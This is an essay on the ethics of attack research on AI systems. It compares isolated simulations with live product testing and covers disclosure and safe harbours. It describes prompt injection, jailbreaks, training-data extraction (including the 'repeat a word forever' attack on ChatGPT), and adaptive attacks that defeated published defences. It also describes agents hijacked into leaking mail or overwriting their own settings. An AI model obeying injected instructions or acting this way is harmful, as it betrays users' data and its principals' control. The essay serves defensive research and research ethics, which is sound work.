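# The Ethics of Studying Attacks on AI Systems: Isolated Simulation, Live Testing and the Release of Attack Tools

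## Attacks on AI systems and where they can be studied

Attack research on AI systems means deliberately making an AI system fail or misbehave in order to understand or fix the weakness. University groups, security companies, government institutes and AI developers all do it. An attack that works in a laboratory may also work on a product that millions of people use, so researchers have to decide where to run it and how much of it to publish. Both decisions can affect people who have no part in the research.

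### Four kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems. Four of its entries matter most for research ethics.

Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system serves the attacker instead of its user. For example, someone might put a line of white text on a white web page about bread, telling any AI that summarises the page to finish with a joke about penguins. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one run of text. NIST likens the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database executes commands that somebody has typed into an ordinary form. A third party writes the hidden text, and it often harms the person using the AI system.

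A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a book-club chatbot never to give away the ending of a detective novel, and a user gets the ending anyway by asking the chatbot to play the murderer writing a confession. Here the attacker is the user, and any harm falls on whoever receives the output.

Data extraction gets a model to reveal information it should not, from its training data or from documents and hidden instructions that accompany a request. Researchers can study it without using anyone's real secrets by planting a "canary", an invented and easily recognised sentence such as "the biscuit tin opens with 4417", in the training data and later trying to get the model to repeat it. Extraction can be easy. NIST cites work in which a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60% of the hidden instructions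 for certain combinations of model and dataset.

Data poisoning alters the material a model learns from to change its later behaviour. A researcher could test this harmlessly by adding pages to a training set that give a made-up capital for an invented country, then asking the trained model for the capital. Developers often assemble training sets from long lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Everyone who later builds on the model inherits the defect.

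All four become more serious when the model is part of an agent, an AI model that acts through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. An injected instruction can make a chatbot write something wrong, but it can also make an agent send messages, delete files or buy things. In one of NIST's examples, a model inside an email program forwards messages to an attacker's inbox.

### The Belmont and Menlo reports

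Medicine had codes for research on human beings long before computer security did. In 1974 the US National Research Act created a commission to identify the principles behind such codes, which the commission set out in the Belmont Report of April 1979. The US health department hosts the text online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The abuses the commission had in mind included the Tuskegee syphilis study, which followed the untreated disease in poor, rural Black men and kept effective treatment from them long after it was generally available.

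The commission settled on three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part and protecting those who cannot decide, so researchers must obtain informed consent. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms, which requires a systematic assessment of both. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from the results, so researchers must not choose subjects merely because they are easy to recruit.

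A group of computer scientists, lawyers and government officials began work on an equivalent for computing in 2009, as the University of Maryland College of Information recounts in *Navigating Controversy in Computing Research*. The US Department of Homeland Security funded the resulting report, *The Menlo Report* (2012), and David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally were its lead authors. The report is guidance without legal force and recommends no particular means of enforcement.

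The Menlo Report, by Dittrich, Kenneally and their colleagues, keeps the Belmont principles but changes how to decide whom they protect. US research regulations define a "human subject" as a living person from whom an investigator obtains data by intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains. A study of software may involve no such person, and computer researchers often concluded that they had no reason to consult an ethics board. The report proposes asking whether the research could harm people, whatever their relation to it. This includes a woman whose correspondence sits on a server under attack, even if no researcher ever contacts her. Respect for persons therefore covers "individuals who are not targets of research yet are impacted".

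The Menlo Report also added a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest. Under it, researchers should find out which laws and contracts apply to their work, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they do. The report treats this principle separately because computing research can fall under many laws at once, sometimes contradictory ones from different countries, and because the people affected are often hard to identify. To help identify them, the report puts a stakeholder analysis first. The term now means a written account of who could be affected by a study and its publication, how, and what the researchers did about it.

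Neither document ranks its principles, and the Menlo Report deliberately leaves room for judgement on beneficence. It warns that trying to avert all risk would discourage useful research and that disregarding risk would harm people, so a defensible study falls somewhere between the two. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) records the framework's later extension to attacks on machine learning, and *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) uses criteria derived from it to grade papers on AI agents that carry out attacks.

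### One study in four settings

A researcher might want to know whether an attacker can make an email assistant leak a message. The assistant is an agent that reads its user's mailbox, summarises it and drafts replies. The attacker sends the user an email containing a hidden instruction. If the attack works, the assistant follows that instruction when the user asks for a summary of the day's messages, and forwards a confidential message to an outside address. The researcher could study this in four settings, which differ mainly in whose machines and data are at risk.

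The simplest place for a researcher to study an attack is a model on her own machine. She downloads a publicly released model, gives it two invented emails as plain text, one containing a secret and the other a hidden instruction, and checks whether the output repeats the secret. No message is sent and nobody else's property is involved. By releasing the model, the developer has consented to its use within the terms of the licence. Studying data extraction instead of prompt injection would raise more ethical concerns, because models sometimes complete a passage with real email addresses or phone numbers from their training data, and the people concerned never agreed to this. The email study raises only a slight concern, which falls under the principle of beneficence. Running it threatens no one, but she also learns little, because a bare model has no mailbox and none of a product's defences.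 The risk comes mostly from publication, since NIST notes that attack text developed on downloadable models can transfer to closed commercial ones.

She learns more from a simulated application with invented users. She builds a mock company with a dozen fictitious employees, fills their mailboxes, and gives the assistant a "send" function that only writes to a log. AgentDojo, a test framework that NIST lists, similarly lets researchers measure how far data returned by a tool can hijack an agent. If the environment also has no path to outside systems, it is an isolated simulation. The fictitious employees cannot be hurt or give consent. Outsiders can be hurt only if something gets out, but they have not consented to that risk. The sandbox is meant to prevent this by blocking the program under test from reaching anything outside its assigned environment.

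The Menlo Report discusses a close parallel, in which a researcher runs live malicious software on her own platform and it could infect other people's computers despite several layers of protection. The report says she should compare that risk with the risks users already face every day and with the value of understanding the software, but it does not conclude that she should stop. Beneficence is hard to satisfy here too, because the barrier may fail and the mock company may be too unlike real ones for the results to be useful.

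If the researcher connects the mock company to a commercial model through her own account, every request travels to the provider's servers, so the test is no longer isolated, although the users are still invented. The attacks use the provider's computing resources, and its security team may spend time investigating if it notices them. Any disruption could also affect other customers, who have not been part of any agreement. The conference organiser USENIX tells authors to weigh this risk. The researcher could lose her account or face a lawsuit, but she has consented for herself. The provider has consented to use within its terms of service, which may or may not allow deliberate attacks. Its consent goes further if it also offers a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow stated conditions.

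A few hundred requests probably cause little material harm, and the principle at stake is respect for law and public interest. The Menlo Report includes contracts and acceptable use policies among the things a researcher must check and respect when designing a study, but it does not make obedience absolute. Where laws conflict with one another or with the public interest, it calls for an ethically defensible justification and a readiness to accept the consequences.

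The last setting is a live product with other people's data in it. The researcher sends her crafted email to an employee of a real firm, and if the attack succeeds, a real message leaks. If she had bought two subscriptions to the same assistant and attacked only her own mailbox, the test would be much closer to the previous case, because the leaked message would be hers. The employee's mailbox also contains emails from clients, colleagues and perhaps a doctor. The advantage of live testing is that she sees the assistant as people use it, with the vendor's filters switched on and a real mailbox behind it.

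Respect for persons is the hardest principle to satisfy here because several parties need to consent. The vendor, the employer and the employee may agree to the test, but the employee's correspondents almost certainly have not, and the Menlo Report states explicitly that one person's consent does not bind the other members of a group. The report allows a service provider to consent for its users when asking each of them is impracticable. It also allows an ethics board to waive consent altogether, but only if the research involves no more than minimal risk. It is hard to see how the leak of a confidential message could meet that condition. A waiver also does not remove liability under privacy and trespass laws that require the consent of the people communicating or of the system's owner.

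Justice also matters here, because the principle forbids choosing targets for convenience, and a small charity without security staff would be the easiest target. A firm that volunteers and understands the risks is a fairer choice, but it may also have better defences than most, which would make the result less representative.

### Coordinated disclosure

Once the attack works in any of these settings, the researcher knows something that could hurt the assistant's users. Computer security researchers customarily respond with coordinated disclosure, which means first telling the party who can fix the flaw, then publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. They regard this as a moral matter as much as a procedural one. "Thinking through the disclosure process is an important part of the ethics," one of them told the interviewers for *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025). The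 Menlo Report treats publication under the principle of justice and identifies timing as the difficulty, since attackers may exploit a published flaw before anyone can repair it.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a user's work files and mail, leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. They told Microsoft and published the details in June, after the flaw was fixed, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). On 3 December 2026, the same team, by then at Cato Networks, described three more flaws with a similar effect. Microsoft had patched the last of them on 15 November, and Cato knew of no affected customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in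 Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

Both rounds went as coordinated disclosure should. But the underlying cause in December 2026 was that Copilot still could not reliably separate untrusted content from legitimate instructions, and Cato's researchers complained of too little progress since their first discovery. Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody can repair the flaw. The vendor of an AI system may be able to block one route of attack while the general weakness remains in its own product and in its competitors'. A delay of some months then protects users against a particular email, but does not settle whether the researcher should ever release an attack tool, meaning code, prompts or data that let someone else run the attack without rediscovering it.

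Researchers who accept all four Menlo principles still disagree about where to test attacks and what to publish when one succeeds. Some test only in isolated simulations, where no outsider's messages are at risk. Others hold that researchers must also test deployed systems (the products and services that people and organisations use), with permission and safeguards. Researchers also dispute whether releasing an attack tool helps defenders more than it helps attackers, or whether a description of the weakness is enough.

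## The case for keeping attack research in isolated simulations

Researchers who attack only simulated systems usually explain why in a short ethics statement at the end of the paper. The first reason they give is that nobody outside the project can be hurt. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), which studies signs of injected instructions in a model's internal activity, states that its experiments used no human subjects, sensitive personal data, live user accounts, production systems or real services. The emails and bank transfers in its examples are fictitious. In *Bad Memory* (2026), which studies injected instructions that become stored in an agent's long-term memory, the only victim is a fictional user.

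A simulation avoids the consent problem that made the live test of an email assistant so hard to justify, because the correspondents are invented too.

The case for simulation rests on better experiments as well as on avoiding harm, which alone would favour doing no attack research at all. In a simulation, researchers can repeat an attack hundreds of times, change one condition while holding the others constant, let the attack run to its destructive end, and put competing defences through the same test.

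### Repeating, varying and completing an attack

Language models respond differently to the same request from one run to the next, so a single success may be luck. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) gave four models 100 attempts each at breaking into a rented server with three deliberately weak services. Earlier studies of this kind typically ran each model one to ten times. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke into all three services in 85 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 61, GPT-4o-mini in 56 and the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder in 25. Anyone who had run Qwen2.5-Coder only once would probably have concluded that it could not break into all three. All four models are now well behind the best available, so the method matters more than the scores.

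Complete records also let researchers catch their own mistakes. An early draft of the study put Claude's refusal rate at 42%. When Erdem rechecked the logs, he found that every supposed refusal was an error message from Anthropic's overloaded servers, which had cut 39 runs short. Erdem has published all 400 logs, which would have been much harder if the target server had held anybody's data. Conditions still differed somewhat between models, since two of them attacked a second copy of the target server and Claude was run at a more random setting than the others by mistake.

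Simulations let researchers vary one condition at a time, which can reveal what makes an attack work. *AutoDojo* (2026) introduces a program that generates new injections to suit the defence in place, and sorts simulated banking tasks by how much the user left for the agent to decide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases where the user left the action open and 13.9% where the user fully specified the task. A bank could hardly run this comparison on real customers, because it would have to ask some of them to phrase payment requests vaguely while exposing them to attack.

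Strong attacks also take many attempts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that GCG, a well-known automated method, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in total, to write an attack string of 20 tokens (word fragments). The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which an outside researcher can get only from a downloaded model. In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) built an attack agent that revises its own instructions and tools after each failure, with up to 16 attempts per target. A failed attempt in their test environments uses some computing time, but on a live service it would be an attack on somebody's system.

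The case for simulation is strongest for destructive attacks. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tests agents that operate computer networks, where one bad command could disconnect an entire organisation. The researchers gave three locally run models six mock tools, which were not connected to a real network, and recorded which unsafe commands the models issued. Some scenarios contained no attack, some a weak one and some a strong one. Others contained a change that the network's owner had approved, to test whether a defence would also block legitimate work.

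Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, studied attacks in which a hijacked agent overwrites, deletes or locks its own memory, instructions or settings, so the damage outlasts the session. Because they knew which runs contained an attack, they could count a detector's false alarms as well as its successes. One detector, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of requests to the operating system, flagged every attack run but also 58 of 60 ordinary runs. Another, a simple decision tree, raised only three false alarms in the same 60 runs, but it could assess just 23 of the 55 attacks. On a live system, the researchers would have had no reliable list of attacks to check either detector against.

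### How to build an isolated study

The researcher from the email example begins with machines that she controls. This can be possible even when the target is commercial software. In *Cuckoo Attack*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested nine combinations of AI coding agents and code editors, and got malicious commands to run in eight. They ran the experiments on an isolated local network to keep pages containing malicious instructions off the public internet, where an injection could hijack a stranger's agent long after the experiments had finished.

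Everything in her mock company is invented, including the passwords. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), a study of injections that unfold over several stages of a long task, specifies that its test contains no real credentials, payment instruments or private communications.

Next she replaces the harmful part of the attack with something inert. To test whether an attacker could plant a lasting instruction in the assistant's memory, she can inject an instruction to store a meaningless phrase. If the phrase is there the next day, she has shown that the attack route works without ever creating working malware. Chen and colleagues used markers of this kind, but treated a marker in memory as proof only that the injected text had persisted. They judged separately, under rules fixed in advance, whether the change was malicious.

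Chen and colleagues also chose addresses ending in ".invalid" as the destination for the stolen message. Internet standards reserve that ending so that nobody can register it. If the assistant somehow sent a real email to such an address, no mailbox would receive it.

The researcher must also stop the assistant from reaching anything else. The most secure way is to block all outbound traffic. A weaker one is to replace every tool that can change something with a simulated version, as she did with the assistant's "send" function. *Blocking at the Boundary* gave the agent's software network access and relied on simulated tools to contain its actions. This works as long as the agent uses only the tools it has been given. Since barriers can fail, a careful researcher also checks afterwards what left the machine. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), a study of how agents behave when their tools malfunction,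 audited all outbound connections after peer reviewers raised the matter, and found no unauthorised contact with third parties.

Each attack needs a matching run without the attack, because agents also make mistakes when they aren't being attacked. For the attacks that went through a model, Chen and colleagues gave both runs the same task, starting files, tools and model settings, and changed only the material carrying the injection. If the assistant forwards the confidential message in both runs, the error can't be attributed to the hidden instruction.

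Finally, the researcher wipes everything and starts the next run from a fresh copy. It is easy to miss some data. One of the scanning tools in Erdem's study kept its findings between runs, so 398 of the 400 runs had access to results from an earlier one. Erdem estimates that this saved each run 5 to 30 seconds at one step and did not change how many steps the models took, but a larger leftover could have spoiled the comparison. Deleting the files also keeps anyone from later mistaking a planted password or a half-finished attack for a real one.

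Few published studies are isolated in every respect. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) simulated the mailboxes and bank accounts but used commercial models under the providers' standard terms, so attack text travelled to outside servers. *Conartist* (2026), which automates attacks on agents that operate a computer, used real operating systems and cloud infrastructure but confined the targets to dedicated test machines. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which studies injections that lie dormant until some condition triggers them, goes further towards live testing. It tested the injections on commercial services through the researchers' own accounts, and the only data that left those accounts was invented and went to a server the researchers controlled. In all three cases the invented data protects other users, but the provider still receives attack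 traffic, which raises questions about terms of service that a fully isolated simulation avoids.

### Why researchers avoid real people's data

The 2026 ethics statements tend to rule out filling the mock mailboxes with real messages, even though anyone can already download them. They give little argument for this, but the reasons follow from the Menlo Report's question of whether the research could harm people, whatever their relation to it.

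An experiment that used real messages would copy them into run logs, onto colleagues' machines, possibly onto a model provider's servers, and into any material the researchers published so that others could check their work. A person who posted a CV to find a job has not agreed to this copying, or to being a test target for software that collects and transmits personal details. A successful attack in this kind of experiment also sends data where it should not go, so if the isolation fails, invented secrets can leak without doing damage.

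Leaked data is worse, because the people in it never chose to make it public. Its circulation itself harms them, and every new copy adds to the harm. A leaked password may also still work, and an agent with internet access that finds one might try it.

The same objections do not apply to all public material. Programming puzzles, for example, raise no privacy concerns. Chen and colleagues took coding exercises and research questions from public collections, and *Blocking at the Boundary* drew some of its scenarios from licensed research data.

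One drawback of synthetic data is that invented people have no web presence. The *Agent Meltdowns* team needed agents to look people up online, but lacked the resources to host a full copy of the internet and did not want to pollute sites such as GitHub and LinkedIn with fake profiles. The team therefore used authors who already had public profiles, and removed names, websites and other identifying details from the logs before publication. This choice is easier to defend because the experiments contained no malicious instructions. Even so, some runs had consequential effects in the real world, so harmless tasks are not a complete safeguard.

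Invented mailboxes are probably also too tidy. Real ones contain old threads, misfiled attachments and plenty of legitimate instructions, such as a colleague's request to forward an invoice to the accountant. A filter has to distinguish that request from an attacker's, and testing it on a mock mailbox with few legitimate requests could make it look more precise than it would be in an office.

### Using a harmless marker on real services

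Some questions seem to require contact with a real service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and an MCP server is a connector that lets an agent read content such as GitHub issues or Slack messages. If strangers can write the text that a connector fetches, they can try to slip instructions to the agent. Researchers could test this by posting an injection on the service and checking whether it reaches their agent, but other people's agents might read the post first.

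In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a way to avoid this. They had built MCPSec, a program that uses only a tool's published description to predict whether the tool is vulnerable to injection. To check the predictions, they needed to know which of 177 tools from 20 widely used connectors were actually vulnerable.

The researchers split the test into two parts. First, they created their own item on the outside service, such as an issue or a message, containing a short meaningless code. They then called the tool and looked for the code in its output, the text an agent would receive. If the code was there, outside content could reach an agent. Afterward, they removed the items they had planted.

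The researchers ran the second half inside a copy of the connector, in their own container. When the connector fetched the item, they replaced the code with real injection text before the connector processed it. Any filter in the connector therefore had to handle a real attack, but the researchers never stored the attack text on anyone else's service.

Zhang and colleagues called a tool vulnerable only if an attacker could control the source, the tool retrieved text from it, and that text was still readable as an instruction. They did not require a model to obey the instruction, because obedience depends heavily on the wording and the model. By this standard, they confirmed 95 of the 177 tools as vulnerable. An attacker could use any of these 95 to get instructions to an agent, but a well-trained agent might still ignore them.

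The other 82 tools remain unresolved. The researchers left a tool untested if their subscription did not allow them to call it, or if the test would have been destructive, irreversible or publicly visible, such as merging or deleting something outside their control. They also set aside tools that return no outside content and sources that are structured data instead of text. The rest met none of these conditions, but the researchers could not prove them safe. The paper does not give a count for each reason, so it is unclear how many tools the researchers left untested for ethical reasons alone.

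One tool that could not be tested updates user groups in Slack. An attacker could write instructions into a group's description, and the tool might return them to the agent when someone later renamed the group. The source code supports this suspicion, but testing it would have required a paid Slack workspace, a special access permission and a role that allows managing groups.

These gaps weaken the study's main result. MCPSec found 94 of the 95 confirmed vulnerabilities, or 98.9%, but it flagged 143 of the 177 tools. A program that flagged every tool would have found all 95. Because some tools are unresolved, it is impossible to know how many of MCPSec's other 49 warnings were false alarms, and MCPSec cannot be judged properly without that number.

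The protocol also requires a copy of the connector that researchers can run themselves, which is partly why Zhang and colleagues chose open-source connectors. Of the 18,770 connectors in the official registry, 3,007 offered a remote address but neither a software package nor a link to source code, so outsiders cannot run the second half of the test on them. The injection text also never passes through GitHub or Slack, so researchers cannot tell from the test whether services like these would have caught it.

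Within these limits, the study produced findings that developers can use. Of the 143 flagged tools, 132 passed on outside text without cleaning it. Zhang and colleagues advise developers to have tools return only what a task needs, since a tool that returns just a count or an identifier gives an attacker little room to write instructions.

### AgentDojo and the defences tested on it

Supporters of simulation also say that it helps produce better defences. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* argues that automated attacks in a shared environment allow systematic and reproducible tests at a scale that manual work cannot match. AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, is the best place to examine this claim and has become a common testing ground for defences against prompt injection.

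AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging service Slack. Each test pairs a user's ordinary request with an attacker's goal, and the attacker's instruction is placed in content that one of the agent's tools will return. *SecOPD* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to resist injections, reports 949 pairs in total, 560 of them in the workspace. Researchers usually report three figures: how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, called the attack success rate. An agent can complete the user's task and achieve the attacker's goal in the same run. *Heads of Security* (2026), which proposes another defence, explains that fixed rules decide each result by checking the final state of the simulated environment, so no human or AI judge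 has to interpret what the agent wrote.

Even a clear rule can produce a misleading result. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests a defence that turns text into an image before the model reads it. The researchers found that no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default instructions, but they saw in the records that the agent had often put off financial actions because details were missing. They therefore told it that it had enough information to act, which removed some of this hesitation and made the test more demanding. They also used 130 pairs from the benchmark, whereas the *SecOPD* team used all 949, so two papers that cite the same benchmark may not have given their defences the same test.

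Nasr and colleagues, a group with members at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. The group adapted its attacks to each defence. One method used a language model to propose variations on an attack, kept those that worked best and repeated the process. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

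Several of the failures occurred on AgentDojo. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text and tells the model not to obey instructions inside it, while Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. With these defences, the success rates of AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks were as low as 1%, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The researchers also tested four filters, which are separate programs that scan text for signs of an attack. Three let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because they did not test all 12 in the same way.

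The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to beat the defences. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human attackers together succeeded in all of them. This part of the research did involve human subjects, but they were volunteers who knew the purpose and the risks.

This evidence supports both sides of the dispute over simulation. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had given several defences undeserved excellent scores, and a company that relied on those scores would have been badly protected. But Nasr and colleagues, including Florian Tramèr, one of AgentDojo's creators, exposed the weakness on the same simulated accounts by changing only the attacker. They conclude that anyone proposing a defence should try hard to break it, and that no such test can prove a defence sound.

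There is less evidence that simulation produces good defences than that it exposes bad ones. *AutoDojo* tested PIGuard again in 2026 with a much stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time without a defence, and PIGuard reduced that to zero. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to PIGuard still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks had without it.

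*CT0* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity work, reports a more encouraging comparison. With no guard, its agent completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks, and attackers succeeded in 16 of 64 attempts. When one version of the model acted as a guard, successful attacks fell to 4, but the agent completed only 13 ordinary tasks. With a second version as the guard, they fell to 2 and the agent still completed 22. A simple pattern-matching filter stopped every attack, so it would rank first on attack success alone, but the agent finished only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 when unguarded. The second guard looks clearly better, but it was tested against just two fixed attacks, and similar tests had made other defences look strong before Nasr and colleagues broke them.

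A different approach is to limit what an agent can do after it reads hostile content. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, restricts how untrusted text can influence the agent's sequence of actions. *The Attacker Moves Second* did not include CaMeL among its 12 defences, so the failures it reports are not evidence against CaMeL.

*Who Pays the Price?* (2026), which introduces StakeBench, a simulated test for web-browsing agents, describes a strong score as "necessary but not sufficient for safe deployment". If that is right, researchers can reject a defence that fails in simulation without testing it on anyone's real mailbox, and they need to consider a live test only for defences that pass.

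## The case for testing deployed products

People use an AI product with its particular filters, connectors and hidden instructions, not a researcher's replica of it. Many researchers therefore conclude that somebody outside the company has to attack the product itself. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for this. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.) Its 23 authors, who had tested commercial models themselves, want companies to stop threatening people who do this work in good faith, and in return they accept strict limits on how researchers do it.

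### Why outsiders want to test the real product

An outsider cannot rebuild a closed system. The researcher with the email assistant can invent a company and fill its mailboxes, but often cannot copy the model, because the developer keeps its design, size and training data secret. Some flaws also exist only in the provider's own service. Longpre and colleagues cite studies in which outsiders removed a model's safety training through the customisation services that providers sell, using methods the paper calls undetectable. A researcher with a downloaded model could have shown that retraining removes safeguards, but not that the provider's checks would fail to detect the retraining.

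A live test can show a researcher that users are exposed, but it may not show her why, and in this respect a replica teaches her more. When a real product refuses a request, she often cannot tell whether a filter caught her input, the model declined or the interface cut the answer short. The provider may also change the model during her study. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

Supporters of live testing also distrust companies to judge their own flaws. A company that finds a serious weakness in its flagship product has commercial reasons to play it down, and outsiders can seldom repeat its internal tests. Inviting outside testers helps only partly, because the company chooses them. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI makes it easier to get into its programmes.

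*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that developers' staff often come from very different places and backgrounds than the people their products harm most. For instance, outside researchers found weaknesses in how models handle languages with little training data. A team that speaks mostly English could easily overlook these weaknesses.

The leading companies' terms of service nevertheless prohibited much of this research in 2024, including jailbreaks. Criminals will ignore such a ban, so it mostly deters people who would have reported what they found. Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers whose accounts had been suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most details to protect the researchers, but one case was public. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had shown that its image generator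 reproduced other people's work.

Nobody knows how many studies such threats have prevented. The paper's account of deterrence is based on informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. The authors note that this sample leaves out anyone who was too worried to start a study.

### Extracting ChatGPT's training data

A clear example of what live testing can find is *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether ChatGPT would reveal text it had memorised in training.

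They began with a known attack that had worked on downloadable models. They collected 50 million tokens of output from gpt-3.5-turbo, which they tested through OpenAI's paid service. Only 0.02% of the tokens belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from a large collection of web text. The figure was at least 0.85% for a related OpenAI model with less training as a chat assistant. Anyone who had stopped there would probably have concluded that the chat training had solved the problem.

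The researchers then asked the model to repeat a single word forever. After a few hundred repetitions it sometimes produced other text, some of it copied directly from its training data. For about $200 they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked for personal details, 16.9% contained memorised ones, including email addresses and phone numbers. To confirm that the model had not made the passages up, they searched for them in nine terabytes of text that was on the internet before ChatGPT existed.

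Testing a replica would almost certainly not have revealed this, because the attack worked on none of the other commercial models the researchers tried. Ordinary questioning of ChatGPT would not have revealed it either. When the researchers gave the chat model the opening of a passage they knew it had memorised, it completed the passage in 3.5% of cases, while the related model did so in 75%. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the team's summary, concludes that testers must examine the underlying model and the finished assistant, and then the whole system as customers use it.

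The study also depended on work that did not involve a live product. The team had used open models, whose training data anyone can search, to develop its method of confirming memorised text.

The study is ethically difficult because the phone numbers belonged to real people. The numbers came from web pages in the training data, not from other customers' conversations, so the researchers didn't break into anyone's account. But each extraction made a new copy of a number without its owner's consent. The best defence of the study is probably that anyone with $200 could already do the same, and that OpenAI could not fix a leak it did not know about.

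The team first noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023, while working on something else, and realised on 31 July that the model's output was training data. It sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, after the customary 90 days. The trick was already partly public by then, because other people had posted about it online in early August without recognising what the model was repeating.

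Around the time of publication, OpenAI began to block prompts of this kind. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT also began warning users that asking it to repeat words forever might break the rules. Neowin's *Asking ChatGPT to repeat a word may now be a violation* found no mention of repeated words in the terms of use, which did prohibit automated data extraction. The block protected people whose details were in the training data, but the warning also meant that researchers could put their accounts at risk by repeating a published test.

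The block was incomplete. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how security staff at Dropbox, which uses OpenAI's models in its products, extracted memorised text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a variation on the attack. They reported it on 24 January 2024, and OpenAI had extended its filter by 29 January. The filter ran on OpenAI's servers, so an outsider could find the gap only by testing the live service.

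With both repairs, the vendor blocked particular methods of attack but left the underlying weakness in place, as had happened with Copilot. As *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* points out, the model memorises its training data and can be made to output it.

### Two proposals from Longpre and colleagues

The 2024 paper proposes that companies make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour. The company agrees not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy, treats their work as authorised under US anti-hacking law, and waives any terms of service that would forbid it. If somebody else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

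A researcher who is legally protected can still lose the account she needs for her work. The paper therefore also proposes a technical safe harbour, under which the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. The company should let anyone it suspends appeal, and restore accounts it suspended wrongly.

One objection is that attackers will pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues have a good answer for lawsuits. The protection depends on what a person did, and a court can examine that afterwards. Someone who stole data or harmed users would not qualify, even if they called themselves a researcher. This answer works less well for account suspensions, because a company that sees a stream of attacks has to decide at once whether to block the account.

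The paper offers two ways round this. Universities or non-profit organisations could vet researchers in advance, give them traceable access to the model and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, independent reviewers could hear appeals after a suspension. The paper concedes that vetting could shut out many researchers if companies accepted only a few partners. Appeals would leave access open to more people, but a suspended researcher may lose weeks of work while waiting.

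The paper also insists that a company must not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that judgment. A promise on those terms does little to reassure a researcher whose findings embarrass the company.

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Longpre and 33 co-authors followed it with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which covers what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. Longpre and Appel summarise the argument in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*: many researchers report nothing, or tell only one developer about a weakness that several share, which leaves the other developers' users exposed.

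They propose a standard flaw report that identifies the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy it violates. If the flaw is in a model's output, the researcher should also report how often it appears, since one bad answer may be a fluke. They also propose that companies pay bounties for safety flaws as well as for conventional security bugs.

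A new Disclosure Coordination Center would receive the reports and pass them to every affected organisation. This seems useful for flaws that many models share, because few researchers know which products contain which model. But the centre would also hold details of unrepaired flaws, so it would need excellent security.

### What live testers promise not to do

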